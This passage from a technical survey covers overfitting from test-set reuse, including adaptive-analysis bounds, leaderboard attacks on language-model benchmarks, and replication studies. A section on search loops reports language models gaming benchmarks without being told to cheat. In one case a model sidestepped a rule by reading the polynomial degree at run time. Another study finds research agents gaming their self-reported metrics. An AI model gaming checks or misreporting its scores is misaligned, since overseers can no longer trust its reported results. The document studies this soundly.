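The monitor argument of Bassily and colleagues also increases the required sample size. At β = 0.05, the imaginary monitor runs the interaction 20 times. If each run has a 5% chance of containing an inaccurate answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The proof can therefore use only 64% of the tolerance, which multiplies the sample size by about 2.4. With a slightly cruder bound on the noise, the factor becomes 2.6, enough to move the crossover from 310 queries to about 1,700.

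A bound with a better growth rate can have far worse constants. The mechanism by Gribelyuk and colleagues needs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ examples for 10,000 queries and would need almost as many for 100, because the proof allows for millions of internal corrections, far more than either number of queries.

Better proofs can probably reduce the constants for the Gaussian mechanism only by a limited amount. Rogers and colleagues tested their bound on the root mean squared error against an analyst who learns how each attribute correlates with a label and then asks the most misleading query possible. With 5,000 examples and up to 50,000 queries, the bound was at most 2.5 times the error this analyst caused. Because the error shrinks as 1/√n, a bound that matched that error exactly would reduce the required sample size by a factor of about six at most. The conversion from a typical error to a 95% guarantee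 leaves more room for improvement.

For Thresholdout, the proven bound was far above the worst observed error, and the gap grew with the number of queries. Either the bound is loose or nobody has found the analyst who causes the most error.

### Guess and Check

A worst-case bound has to allow for the most damaging analyst, even if the actual developer hardly overfits at all. Rogers and colleagues designed a procedure called Guess and Check that gives narrower intervals when little overfitting occurs, without assuming anything about the developer. The server splits its data at random into a guess set and a holdout set. For each query, any method may use the guess set to propose an answer and an interval around it. The server then does the following:

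1. It computes the query's average on the holdout set and a margin of error for that average.
2. If the proposed interval contains the holdout average together with its whole margin, the server releases the guess and its interval.
3. If it does not, the guess has failed. The server releases the holdout average instead, rounded as coarsely as the width of the proposed interval permits.

The proposed interval can come from an unproven rule of thumb, because the guarantee comes entirely from the check. The margin for each check depends on the number of possible transcripts. An interval that passes reveals only that it passed, so the margin grows very slowly while intervals keep passing. A failure reveals a rounded average, which greatly increases the number of possible transcripts and widens the margin for every later check.

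Suppose the holdout set has 2,000 examples, every proposed interval is ±0.1, and the margins come from Hoeffding's inequality. The margin for the first query is 0.034, so a guess passes if it is within 0.066 of the holdout average. If the first 99 guesses all pass, the margin for the hundredth is 0.059. If the hundredth fails, the next margin rises to 0.076, and a guess must be within 0.024 of the holdout average to pass. After two more failures in a row, the server could no longer answer with intervals of ±0.1, though it could continue with wider ones.

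Rogers and colleagues ran experiments with up to 40,000 queries and 20 runs per setting. Most queries were random and did not depend on earlier answers. A query was hard, meaning it combined earlier queries so as to overfit, only when its number in the series was a perfect square. A series of 40,000 therefore has 199 hard queries, and they become rarer as it goes on.

Guess and Check, using guesses from the Gaussian mechanism, answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for that mechanism allowed. It also beat the better of two simple baselines, sample splitting and rounding the answers, on datasets of 2,000 examples or more. With 2,000 examples, splitting allows only seven queries in the running case.

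With 8,000 examples or more, the server could answer nearly 100 times as many queries when the guesses came from Thresholdout rather than the Gaussian mechanism. For queries with a population value of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.05, checking the guesses with a sharper inequality that uses the variance also increased the number of queries by a factor of almost 100 on the larger datasets. Lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.5% made almost no difference.

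In another experiment, with 30,000 examples, the proposed interval started at ±0.06 and grew by 40% after each failure, up to a maximum of ±0.17. Only four guesses failed in 40,000 queries. The guaranteed width was almost always within a factor of two of the largest error that had occurred.

These results depend on favourable conditions. Rogers and colleagues tuned each mechanism's settings to this series of queries, and an analyst who asked only hard queries would cause many more failures. The guarantee would still hold, but the server would soon have to widen its intervals or stop. An evaluator therefore can't use Guess and Check to calculate in advance how many examples a given number of queries will need.

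### Test sets of a few hundred to a few thousand examples

Many test sets are much smaller than the ones in the published charts. The next table starts from the sample size and gives the number of queries each method allows in the running case.

| Examples, n | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, sample splitting | Adaptive, Gaussian mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 1 | none |
| 1,000 | 12 million | 3 | none |
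| 3,000 | more than 10²⁴ | 10 | none |
| 10,000 | more than 10⁸⁰ | 28 | 2 |

Below about 6,400 examples, the Gaussian mechanism has no guarantee at this tolerance, even for one query. With 1,000 examples, the bound from Jung and colleagues puts a single answer within 0.25 of the population value. For 100 queries it gives 0.92, which is useless because always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5. The bound from Rogers and colleagues does not help at these sizes either, since it needs about 7,300 examples for a single query.

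Adding noise to a small test's scores can still weaken an attack, but an evaluator with 3,000 examples cannot use these theorems to state an error bar of 0.1 for adaptive queries.

Splitting 3,000 examples gives ten reliable answers to a developer who adapts after every score. A server that only accepts or rejects models, and rarely accepts, can support far more rounds with the same number of examples. Guess and Check may allow many more numerical answers from a few thousand examples if most of its guesses pass.

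The tolerance of 0.1 is also too loose for many comparisons, since developers often choose between models whose scores differ by one or two percentage points. At a tolerance of 0.02, Hoeffding's inequality requires 4,612 examples for a single fixed query, so a test of 3,000 examples can't guarantee that tolerance under any column of the table. Comparing two similar models takes fewer examples. If they disagree on 2% of questions, Bernstein's inequality, adjusted for differences that range from −1 to 1, requires about 615 examples to estimate one fixed difference to within 0.02.

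## Controlled experiments: deliberate overfitting of a test set

The sample sizes in the previous section protect against any analyst. Experiments can measure how much error a particular analyst causes if the experimenters invent the population, and so know its true values, or estimate those values from a second sample that the analyst never touches. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and if its error comes close to a proven bound, nobody can improve that bound by much. But the experimenters choose the analyst, so the results don't show how often ordinary developers overfit by accident.

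### Choosing noise attributes with the holdout set

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout by imitating a common way of building a classifier, in which an analyst picks attributes that correlate with the label, checks them on the holdout set, and combines the ones that pass. The design follows a 1983 simulation by David Freedman, who selected variables and fitted a regression on the same data and found apparently significant relationships where none existed.

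The training set and the holdout set each have 10,000 examples. Every example has 10,000 attributes drawn from a standard normal distribution and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin flip, so every classifier is right half the time on new data. The analyst keeps an attribute if its correlations with the label on the two sets have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation. From these, the analyst takes the k attributes with the largest training correlations, flips the sign of the negatively correlated ones, adds them all up, and uses the sign of the total as the prediction.

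With k = 500 and an ordinary holdout set, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, averaged over 100 runs. If the analyst had fixed the classifier in advance, its holdout score would have been within 1.4 percentage points of 50% with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The actual error was more than nine times that bound.

A short calculation gives the same score. An attribute passes the filter with probability 2 × 0.159², or about 5%, so roughly 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass. Their holdout correlations average about 0.015 in the chosen direction. Over 500 attributes, this moves the total by 7.6 towards the correct label. The total's standard deviation is √500, or 22.4, so the shift is 0.34 standard deviations and the classifier is right on about 63% of the holdout examples.

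This attack uses 10,000 correlations and one final accuracy score. Only the last query depends on earlier holdout answers, as in the majority vote of random guessers. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not prevent the error, because the analyst would still choose attributes and judge the final classifier on the same data. Statisticians have special corrections for some fixed two-step procedures like this one, but Thresholdout can be used without knowing which procedure the analyst follows.

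The researchers then put Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set, with a threshold of 0.04 and a noise parameter of 0.01. Chance correlations on the holdout set are about 0.01. Thresholdout returns either the training correlation or the holdout correlation plus noise of similar size, so the analyst can learn little about these chance correlations. The final classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout set. Its reported accuracy could still be off by up to about 0.04, because Thresholdout returns the training score when it is within about 0.04 of the holdout score.

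A server could also pass this test by hiding everything, including real patterns, so a second experiment included 20 attributes that were related to the label. Each had a mean of 0.06 times the label, and a classifier that summed just those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst found a good classifier and did not overfit. Both experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so the results show that Thresholdout worked against this analyst but don't establish that the same settings are safe against every analyst.

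### The most misleading query

The analyst in that test gives all the chosen attributes equal weight, which wastes information about how strongly each one correlates with the label. Rogers and colleagues worked out the best final query for similar data. Each example is a string of k + 1 random signs, with the last sign as the label. The analyst first asks, for each of the k features, on what fraction aⱼ of the examples it matches the label. The final query is the accuracy of a weighted vote in which feature j has weight

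ln(aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ)).

A feature that matches the label on 51% of examples gets twice the weight of one that matches on 50.5%, and a feature that matches on less than 50% gets a negative weight. Rogers and colleagues proved that if the server reports exact averages, no other query based on those answers has a larger root mean squared error than this weighted vote. With 1,000 examples and 101 random features, weighting the votes raises the expected score on the sample from 0.60 to about 0.62.

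This attack produced a measured error within a factor of 2.5 of the proven bound for the Gaussian mechanism, with 5,000 examples and up to 50,000 queries. The error was averaged over 100 runs, and the noise level for each number of queries was the one that minimized the bound.

For 50,000 queries, the formula gives an error bound of about 0.63, which is of no use because a server that always answered 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The bound is within a factor of 2.5 of the measured error, so that error must have been at least 0.25. The answers themselves are therefore unreliable at this sample size and noise level, and no better proof could make them meet a tolerance of 0.1.

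Thresholdout's measured error stayed far below the proven bound, even after Rogers and colleagues adjusted the final query to cause as much error as possible. They got similar results with attacks that used several adaptive queries and were based on the fingerprinting lower bounds.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

A leaderboard can reveal much less information than a server that answers every query. At a fixed tolerance, the Ladder needs only on the order of log k examples to track the best score among k submissions, but this bound assumes there is only one score to improve. Allouah and Duchi studied benchmarks with d criteria, such as accuracy on d tasks. After each submission, the user chooses how much weight to give each criterion, and the server reports only the best weighted score so far.

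Suppose three models score (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) on two criteria, in that order. With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 0.6 to 0.5. With all the weight on the second criterion, the third model scores 0.9 and the others at most 0.6. Each new model is therefore the best so far under some weighting, by a margin of at least 0.1. Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the length of the longest such sequence for a given margin. With a single criterion and a margin of 0.1, it is 11, because the best score can rise by 0.1 at most ten times. With freely chosen weightings, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

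An analyst can use such a sequence to get answers to arbitrary adaptive queries. The analyst first prepares the score profiles and, for each one, a weighting under which it wins. To learn a query's average, the analyst submits a model with the next profile, shifting all of its scores by a small multiple of the query. The profile's winning margin is large enough that the shifted model still wins under its weighting, whatever the query's average is. The best score so far is then the new model's own score, and the analyst subtracts the known part to get the query's average.

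An accurate leaderboard would answer as many adaptive queries as the frontier capacity allows, and Steinke and Ullman's fingerprinting attack shows that answering k such queries requires on the order of √k examples. If the number of criteria is fixed, the capacity is constant and the required sample size grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the capacity exceeds k and the required sample size rises to order √k. It rises no further, because a server can always use a general mechanism for adaptive queries, which needs only order √k examples.

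The problem remains even if the server hides the scores and reveals only which model is best. The analyst can submit two models with the same profile, one shifted by the unknown average and the other by a chosen threshold. The winner shows which is larger, and repeating this with new thresholds narrows down the average. Restricting the weightings helps much more than hiding the scores. If users can look at only one criterion at a time, the capacity for a margin of 0.1 is 10d + 1, so the number of criteria must be of order k before the lower bound reaches √k.

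When the capacity is small, a mechanism called the Frontier Ladder needs nearly the fewest samples possible. It stores a submission's scores, with added noise, only if they would raise the best score by enough under some allowed weighting. These theorems leave their constants unspecified, so they don't give the number of examples that a benchmark with, say, five criteria needs.

Allouah and Duchi also simulated the construction with 2,000 examples and 4,096 submissions. With 36 criteria, the analyst could see the chance fluctuation of every random predictor submitted. The 90th-percentile error over 1,000 runs was more than four times as large as with one fixed weighting. However, the construction divides every fluctuation by 192 so that it fits inside the margin, which keeps the error below about half a percentage point. The simulation confirms that more criteria reveal more of these fluctuations,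 but it doesn't show how large the error would be on a real benchmark.

### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four benchmarks that test language models on several tasks. They used routers, which send each prompt to one of two models. They chose each pair using separate calibration examples, looking for models that tended to fail on different questions. For HELM Capabilities, a suite of five test scenarios, the pair was Grok 4 and o3. A router that picks between the two models at random has an expected score halfway between theirs. Allouah and Duchi could calculate a router's score from the saved results without running either model.

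The analyst submitted thousands of random routers and received one of two kinds of feedback. With feedback on one criterion, the server revealed a router's overall score only if that score set a new record. With feedback on many criteria, the server revealed a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The analyst then took the promising routers among those revealed and built a final router that sent each prompt to the model most of them chose. Only this last submission depended on the feedback.

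In each of 250 trials, the experimenters randomly divided the remaining examples into a reused test set and a held-out set about twice as large. The score gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the published best score and the best score on the held-out set during a trial. The table below gives its 90th percentile across trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the original models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

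| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | Submissions | Score gap, many criteria | Score gap, one criterion | False winners, many criteria | False winners, one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
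| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out set in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, with feedback on many criteria, its average rank was 1.3 on the reused set and 5.7 on the held-out set.

The analyst saw far more scores with many criteria than with one. On HELM Capabilities, the analyst saw the scores of about 1,018 random routers per trial with many criteria, but only about two with one criterion. On HELM Lite, the analyst saw about 12,964 with many criteria and almost none with one, which explains why the attack with one criterion hardly ever worked there.

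On the other three benchmarks, feedback on one criterion still led to a false winner in more than half the trials. The analyst had only about two revealed routers to combine, so the benefit probably came mostly from selecting the luckiest of thousands of submissions, which can also happen with queries fixed in advance. For 32,768 fixed queries on 1,064 examples, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound allow errors of about eight percentage points, so a gap of 3.86 points is no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

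Even the average gap with many criteria, 8.36 points, is within the running case's tolerance of 0.1, or 10 points. The attack still produced false winners in 95% of trials, because the leading models' scores were often closer together than that. Identifying the best model therefore requires a much smaller tolerance than roughly estimating its accuracy.

Requiring larger improvements before revealing a score lowers the false-winner rate but does not eliminate false winners. With a minimum improvement of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the rate was 66.8% for feedback on many criteria and 8.4% for feedback on one. Larger minimums lowered the rates further but also hid real improvements, which eventually made the published best scores less accurate.

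The attack relies on conditions that ordinary development may not meet. The analyst deliberately chose two models with complementary errors, and the random routers were useful only after the analyst had seen both models' task scores. On every benchmark, the false-winner rate for many criteria equaled the share of trials in which the server revealed both sets of scores, so the attack apparently worked whenever the server revealed them. Few developers would submit 32,768 random routers, however, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work has a similar effect. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and check whether the improvements persist on fresh examples. Bertran and colleagues instead look for the property of ordinary research that keeps the gap small.

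### Search loops that exploit a benchmark unprompted

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the attack themselves. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) gave language models a score to improve and did not tell them to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rewrote graphics-processor programs for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round, the model received its program's speed and the correctness of its results on three configurations, such as three input sizes. The search kept a new program only if it scored higher than the previous best. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program on a configuration not used in the search.

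The searches produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. Of these, 16 (30%) were not at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration, or gave wrong results there. Gallego attributes the 16 failures to four causes:

- **Tuning to the measured configurations (nine programs).** Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree that the search measured. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original there, but at degree 3 it ran at only 0.90 times the original speed.
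- **Errors in code that the search never ran (two programs).** A program by Gemini was 36.5 times as fast on the measured configurations, but a wrong constant made its results incorrect on the held-out one.
- **Dependence on the statistics of the measured cases (three programs).** Another program by Gemini worked well when the input values were evenly spread. Its speed-up fell from 6.87 to 1.02 when a few values dominated.
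- **Hardware limits (two programs).** The original program already ran at nearly the maximum possible speed on the held-out configuration, so a real improvement had no room to show.

Only the group of three programs resembles statistical overfitting, and even there the problem is closer to a change of population than to an unlucky sample. The three measured configurations formed a fixed grid, and the held-out one was deliberately different, so the programs did not exploit the sampling error that Hoeffding's inequality or differential privacy controls. Gallego also calculates how many configurations a guarantee would require if they were random draws. Counting transcripts in the same way as for other short replies gives about 530 configurations for ten accept-or-reject decisions at a tolerance of 0.1. With the detailed speed measurements that the models actually received, the number rises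 to about 67,000.

Separately, three of the study's 12 cryptographic task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and four final programs contained code written specially for it. All four passed the held-out test, so they count as successes in the 30% failure rate. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because the models' instructions contained part of the test.

Gallego ran all three models on these three tasks again, with and without the disclosure, to isolate the effect of the leak. With the disclosure, four of the nine programs had special code for the held-out configuration. Without it, none of those four cases remained, though GPT-5.5 wrote code for one held-out size that it could have known from public standards. The pass rate hardly changed, from seven of nine programs with the disclosure to eight without it, but the leak had hidden a failure on one task.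 On the held-out configuration, GPT-5.5's program for that task ran 2.31 times as fast as the original with the disclosure and 0.68 times as fast without it.

*AIRA_2* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI research agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine learning competitions. It attributes the gap between validation and test scores to agents gaming their self-reported metrics and to using one validation set for both search and final selection. Bugs can also inflate the validation scores. More validation examples or noisier answers can reduce the error from reusing the validation set, but they do not stop an agent from reporting a false score.

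Gallego's 30% is a rough figure, because it comes from one search per task and model on a single type of chip. A language model also assigned the causes of failure, and a second model working independently agreed on 15 of 21 programs. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one found a different shortcut with nearly the same loss of speed on the held-out configuration, one again produced a program that worked everywhere, and one found no improvement.

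Rules in the task description did not prevent the tuning. The description for the polynomial task forbade fixing the degree in the code, so Opus 4.7's program read the degree at run time and used the fast path if it was 2. An unpredictable held-out configuration was more effective. GPT-5.5 had written special code for power-of-two grid sizes, and the held-out tests exposed this because Gallego had chosen sizes of 192 and 1,536.

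## Observation of real benchmarks: less overfitting than the worst case allows

Developers tuned image classifiers on the same few test sets for about a decade, mostly without intending to exploit them. To measure how far the classifiers' scores had drifted from the population values, researchers needed examples on which nobody had received feedback. They got these by building new test sets and by using test data that competition organisers had kept back.

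### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection that the original images came from, and 10,000 for ImageNet from the photo site Flickr, with upload dates close to those of the original images. Labellers followed the original instructions. The researchers then tested published models from about ten years of work, and all of them scored lower on the new images than on the original test sets.

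| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

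Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the 95% interval for a model's accuracy extends at most about one point either way. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, although adaptive overfitting should have hurt them most, since their developers had more previous results to learn from. A gain of one point on the original test corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet test.

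That leaves a difference between the old and new populations, and Recht and colleagues showed how easily one can arise. They asked at least ten people whether each candidate ImageNet image belonged to its class, and built three new test sets that differed in the share who said yes. That share averaged 71% for the original images. On the new set where it averaged 73%, the models' average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the set where the share averaged 85%, and 2.1 points higher where it averaged 93%. The images in all three sets were correctly labelled, so the choice among valid images changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

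The experiment doesn't rule out all overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. The slope without reuse is also unknown. If stronger models naturally lose less accuracy on harder images, that trend could mask a little overfitting.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's competitions avoid this difficulty because the test examples are usually split at random into a public part, used for the live leaderboard, and a private part. The private part can therefore stand in for fresh data. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared scores on the two parts in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

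Thirty-four of these competitions used accuracy as the score. In 33 of them, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one. The organisers of the other one confirmed that its split was not properly random. In all but five competitions, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about two percentage points, and it was negative as often as positive. Of those five, one was the competition with the faulty split, three had a public or private part of between 90 and 209 examples, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

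Of the four largest accuracy competitions, a speech recognition contest had the most submissions relative to the size of its public test set, with 24,263 submissions scored on 3,171 examples. On a yes-or-no test of that size, a majority vote of 24,263 random guessers would score about 0.99 instead of 0.50. Among the top tenth of the real submissions, private scores tended to be slightly higher than public ones, the opposite of overfitting. In a contest about insurance purchases, the public scores of the top tenth were too high by only about one point.

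A more sensitive test did find some evidence of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test data would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Improbably large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first submissions, as one would expect from mild overfitting. But the test assumes that submissions are independent, although many came from the same software libraries, and with 200,000 examples it detects gaps too small to matter. Based on the competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

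### Language benchmarks

The evidence about language models is less direct. If a large language model scores lower on a new test set than on the old one, the drop could reflect contamination as well as adaptive overfitting, because the old questions may have been in the training data.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, from October 2026, avoids this by making its own splits. The researchers trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three GLUE language tasks. In each run they drew new training, validation and test sets, trained a model with 30 random hyperparameter settings, and picked the best setting once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score inflated the result on every benchmark, but the inflation was small compared with the variation between splits. The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers tuned all of them on the test set.

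The largest language model in the study had 142 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The 30 settings were drawn at random, so none depended on earlier test scores, and the ordinary union bound covers the whole procedure. The study therefore measures the overfitting from choosing the best of 30 fixed queries, and provides little evidence about overfitting from months of adaptive work on a chatbot leaderboard.

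### Research agents and 32-token solutions

AI research agents adapt to their scores, and experimenters can restart them with no memory of earlier runs. In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues used such restarts to measure how much a successful solution depends on the validation set. Their eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images, modelling language and training a reward model. For most tasks, they randomly split the standard evaluation data into a validation half, which the agent could query for scores, and a holdout half, which it could not.

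The agent, an instance of Claude Opus, tried each task up to several hundred times and received the exact validation score each time. Whenever an attempt set a record, the experimenters also scored it on the holdout. The two scores stayed close throughout on all eight tasks. In separate runs with one-bit feedback, the two scores differed by at most 1.9 percentage points on the five classification tasks.

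A second agent then read the first one's notes and described the solution behind each record in a message limited to either 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words). One message gives a type of image network, its layer widths, the learning rate and the batch size. A third agent, the reproducer, received the message, the training data and some starter code, but no validation data. At either length, it came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 records. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Reproducers given an empty message only reached about the level of the first agent's first attempt, so the messages carried the later improvements.

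The counting bound for transcripts also applies to these messages. With at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size V, there are at most V^(B+1) messages, so the reproducer's validation score is within

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/β)) / (2n))

of its population value, except with probability β. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token message gives a margin of 0.20 with 5,000 examples and 0.06 with 50,000. A tolerance of 0.1 requires about 19,200 examples, however many attempts the first agent made. The margin is much wider than the gaps in the experiment, partly because the formula counts every string of 32 tokens and nearly all of them are nonsense. It also applies only to the reproducer's model. The first agent's model may depend on the validation set in ways the message leaves out.

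If compression separates sound solutions from overfitted ones, an overfitted solution should fail to reproduce from a short message. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed on all 38, and on 6 of the other 64. These agents had trained directly on the validation examples, so the check is weaker evidence about the subtler overfitting that comes from seeing only scores.

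The random split also can't rule out bias from Claude's training. Claude may have learned which methods do well on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and those methods became popular partly through results on the same images that Bertran and colleagues divided in two. Any resulting bias would raise scores on both halves equally, so no gap would appear. The gene-expression task, whose data are synthetic, doesn't have this problem, and all four of its records reproduced from 32 tokens.

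### Short descriptions

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) introduced the idea that good solutions don't overfit because they are easy to describe. They imagine an expert who knew everything about the field but fell asleep when the test set was created. The description length of a model is the number of bits needed to tell this expert how to reproduce the result. Since the expert knows nothing about the test set, a description of k bits limits overfitting just as a k-bit transcript does.

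For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, they count 426 bits if the expert already knows the recipe for AlexNet, whose developers probably didn't use the 2012 test set. The network's top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among its five best guesses, was 4.49% on 50,000 images. With 95% confidence, its top-5 error on the whole population is at most 7.39%. Including AlexNet's recipe in the message increases its length to 729 bits and raises the limit to 8.49%.

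If the 426-bit estimate is right, adaptive overfitting can account for at most 2.9 points of ResNet-152's top-5 accuracy. On the new ImageNet images, average top-5 accuracy across the models that Recht and colleagues tested fell by 8.2 points, so most of a drop that large must have another cause.

Counting bits requires judgement, particularly about what the expert knows. Arora and Zhang don't let the message simply name batch normalisation, a training technique developed after 2012, since it may have become popular because it raised benchmark scores. The reproducers in the agent study recognise the term, so a 32-token message to them can leave out many bits that Arora and Zhang would count.

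### Clear records

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers protect benchmarks without meaning to. Researchers who build only on results that clearly beat the previous best respond to roughly the same information that the Ladder would release. The agents' success with one-bit feedback fits this account because it means good research doesn't need exact scores, but it doesn't show that people who see exact scores ignore small differences. Allouah and Duchi found that the protection is also weaker on leaderboards with several criteria.

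### Similar models

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When one model's score is too high by chance, the others' scores are therefore likely to be too high as well. The union bound adds the probabilities of these overlapping errors, so it overstates the chance that at least one score is far off.

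Suppose every model has a population value of 75.6%, the average for the 66 models, and the evaluator wants every score on 50,000 images to be within one point of that value. The standard deviation of a score is 0.192 points, so an error of one point is 5.21 standard deviations. Under the normal approximation, an error at least that large in either direction has probability 1.93 × 10⁻⁷. With a failure probability of 0.05, the plain union bound allows 0.05/(1.93 × 10⁻⁷), or about 259,000 models fixed in advance.

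If two models agree on 85% of images, their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.59. Choose one model as a reference. When another model's score is a full point too high, the reference's score is at least 2.3 standard deviations too high in about 87% of cases. We can therefore split the failures in which some score is too high into two events:

1. The reference is at least 2.3 standard deviations too high. This has probability 0.0107, and we count it only once.
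2. Another model is a full point too high although the reference is not. For each model this has probability 9.65 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.135, or 1.30 × 10⁻⁸.

We allot half of the failure probability, 0.025, to scores that are too high. Subtracting 0.0107 leaves 0.0143, which is enough for 0.0143/(1.30 × 10⁻⁸), or about 1.1 million models. The same argument works for scores that are too low, so 1.1 million similar models count as only about 259,000 separate queries. Mania and colleagues get the same fourfold improvement from exact binomial probabilities.

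The similarity saves little data. Without it, 1.1 million models would need about 55,000 images instead of 50,000. Mania and colleagues raise the number of models to 100 million by also assuming that every model classifies the easy images correctly and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Arora and Zhang object that this assumption is hard to verify.

Similarity between models could help more when queries are adaptive, because the union bound must then cover every model the analyst might have submitted after any possible series of scores. If each of these models is close enough to some model in a small set, the error of exact averages can grow as slowly as k^(1/4), about the same rate as with the Gaussian mechanism. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, 20 randomly chosen models agreed on 97.5% of images. But the search actually tried those designs, and the theorem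 also assumes similarity among the designs it would have tried if the scores had been different.

### Many classes and forgetful analysts

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which makes it hard to find the right label by trial and error. Feldman and colleagues' best attack used a good model's predictions to narrow down the likely labels, and it raised that model's score by about three points with 5,000 queries on the 50,000 test images. On a yes-or-no test of the same length, the majority vote of 5,000 random guessers gains about ten points. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how the largest possible overestimate depends on the number of classes, queries and examples.

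The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. Forty of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, which organisers normally choose for two-class problems, and showed much the same overall pattern. Two of the agents' tasks, income and sentiment, also had only two classes.

People may also overfit less than the worst case allows because they don't use all the information they receive. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models an analyst whose knowledge changes with each answer. The analyst may gradually forget old answers or give the earliest ones the most weight. The error bounds range from those for fixed queries to those for fully adaptive ones, depending on how strong these tendencies are. Arora and Zhang consider the idea that researchers have short memories interesting but untestable. It also doesn't seem to explain why the research agents did not overfit,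 since they kept a written log of every attempt.

### Two readings of the record

One conclusion is that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic to guide practice. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable, and think that shifts in the population may be the more pressing problem. The speech contest is evidence for this view. In the running case, the guarantee for the Gaussian mechanism requires 923,000 examples for 10,000 adaptive queries. The contest had more than twice as many submissions and only 3,171 public examples, so an organiser who insisted on the guarantee would have cancelled it. Yet the public scores of its best entries were off by only about a point.

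One objection is that these results describe particular analysts, mostly people working towards a single score. The theorems hold for every analyst, and they are the only protection when the analyst changes. Rankings also stayed stable partly because everyone had tuned on the same data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* cites a 2026 experiment in which one model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of the ADMET leaderboards for drug properties.

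Automated agents change both how often a test set is queried and how strongly candidates are optimized against it. In the self-improvement experiments by Sun and colleagues, a single run compared up to 1,600 candidates on as few as 2,000 examples. Twenty-two runs of 1,600 candidates would roughly equal the 35,247 submissions to the largest Kaggle accuracy contest, which had 249,344 public examples. In the experiments with 2,000 examples, nearly a fifth of the changes accepted by the simplest rule were not real improvements, though they did little lasting harm.

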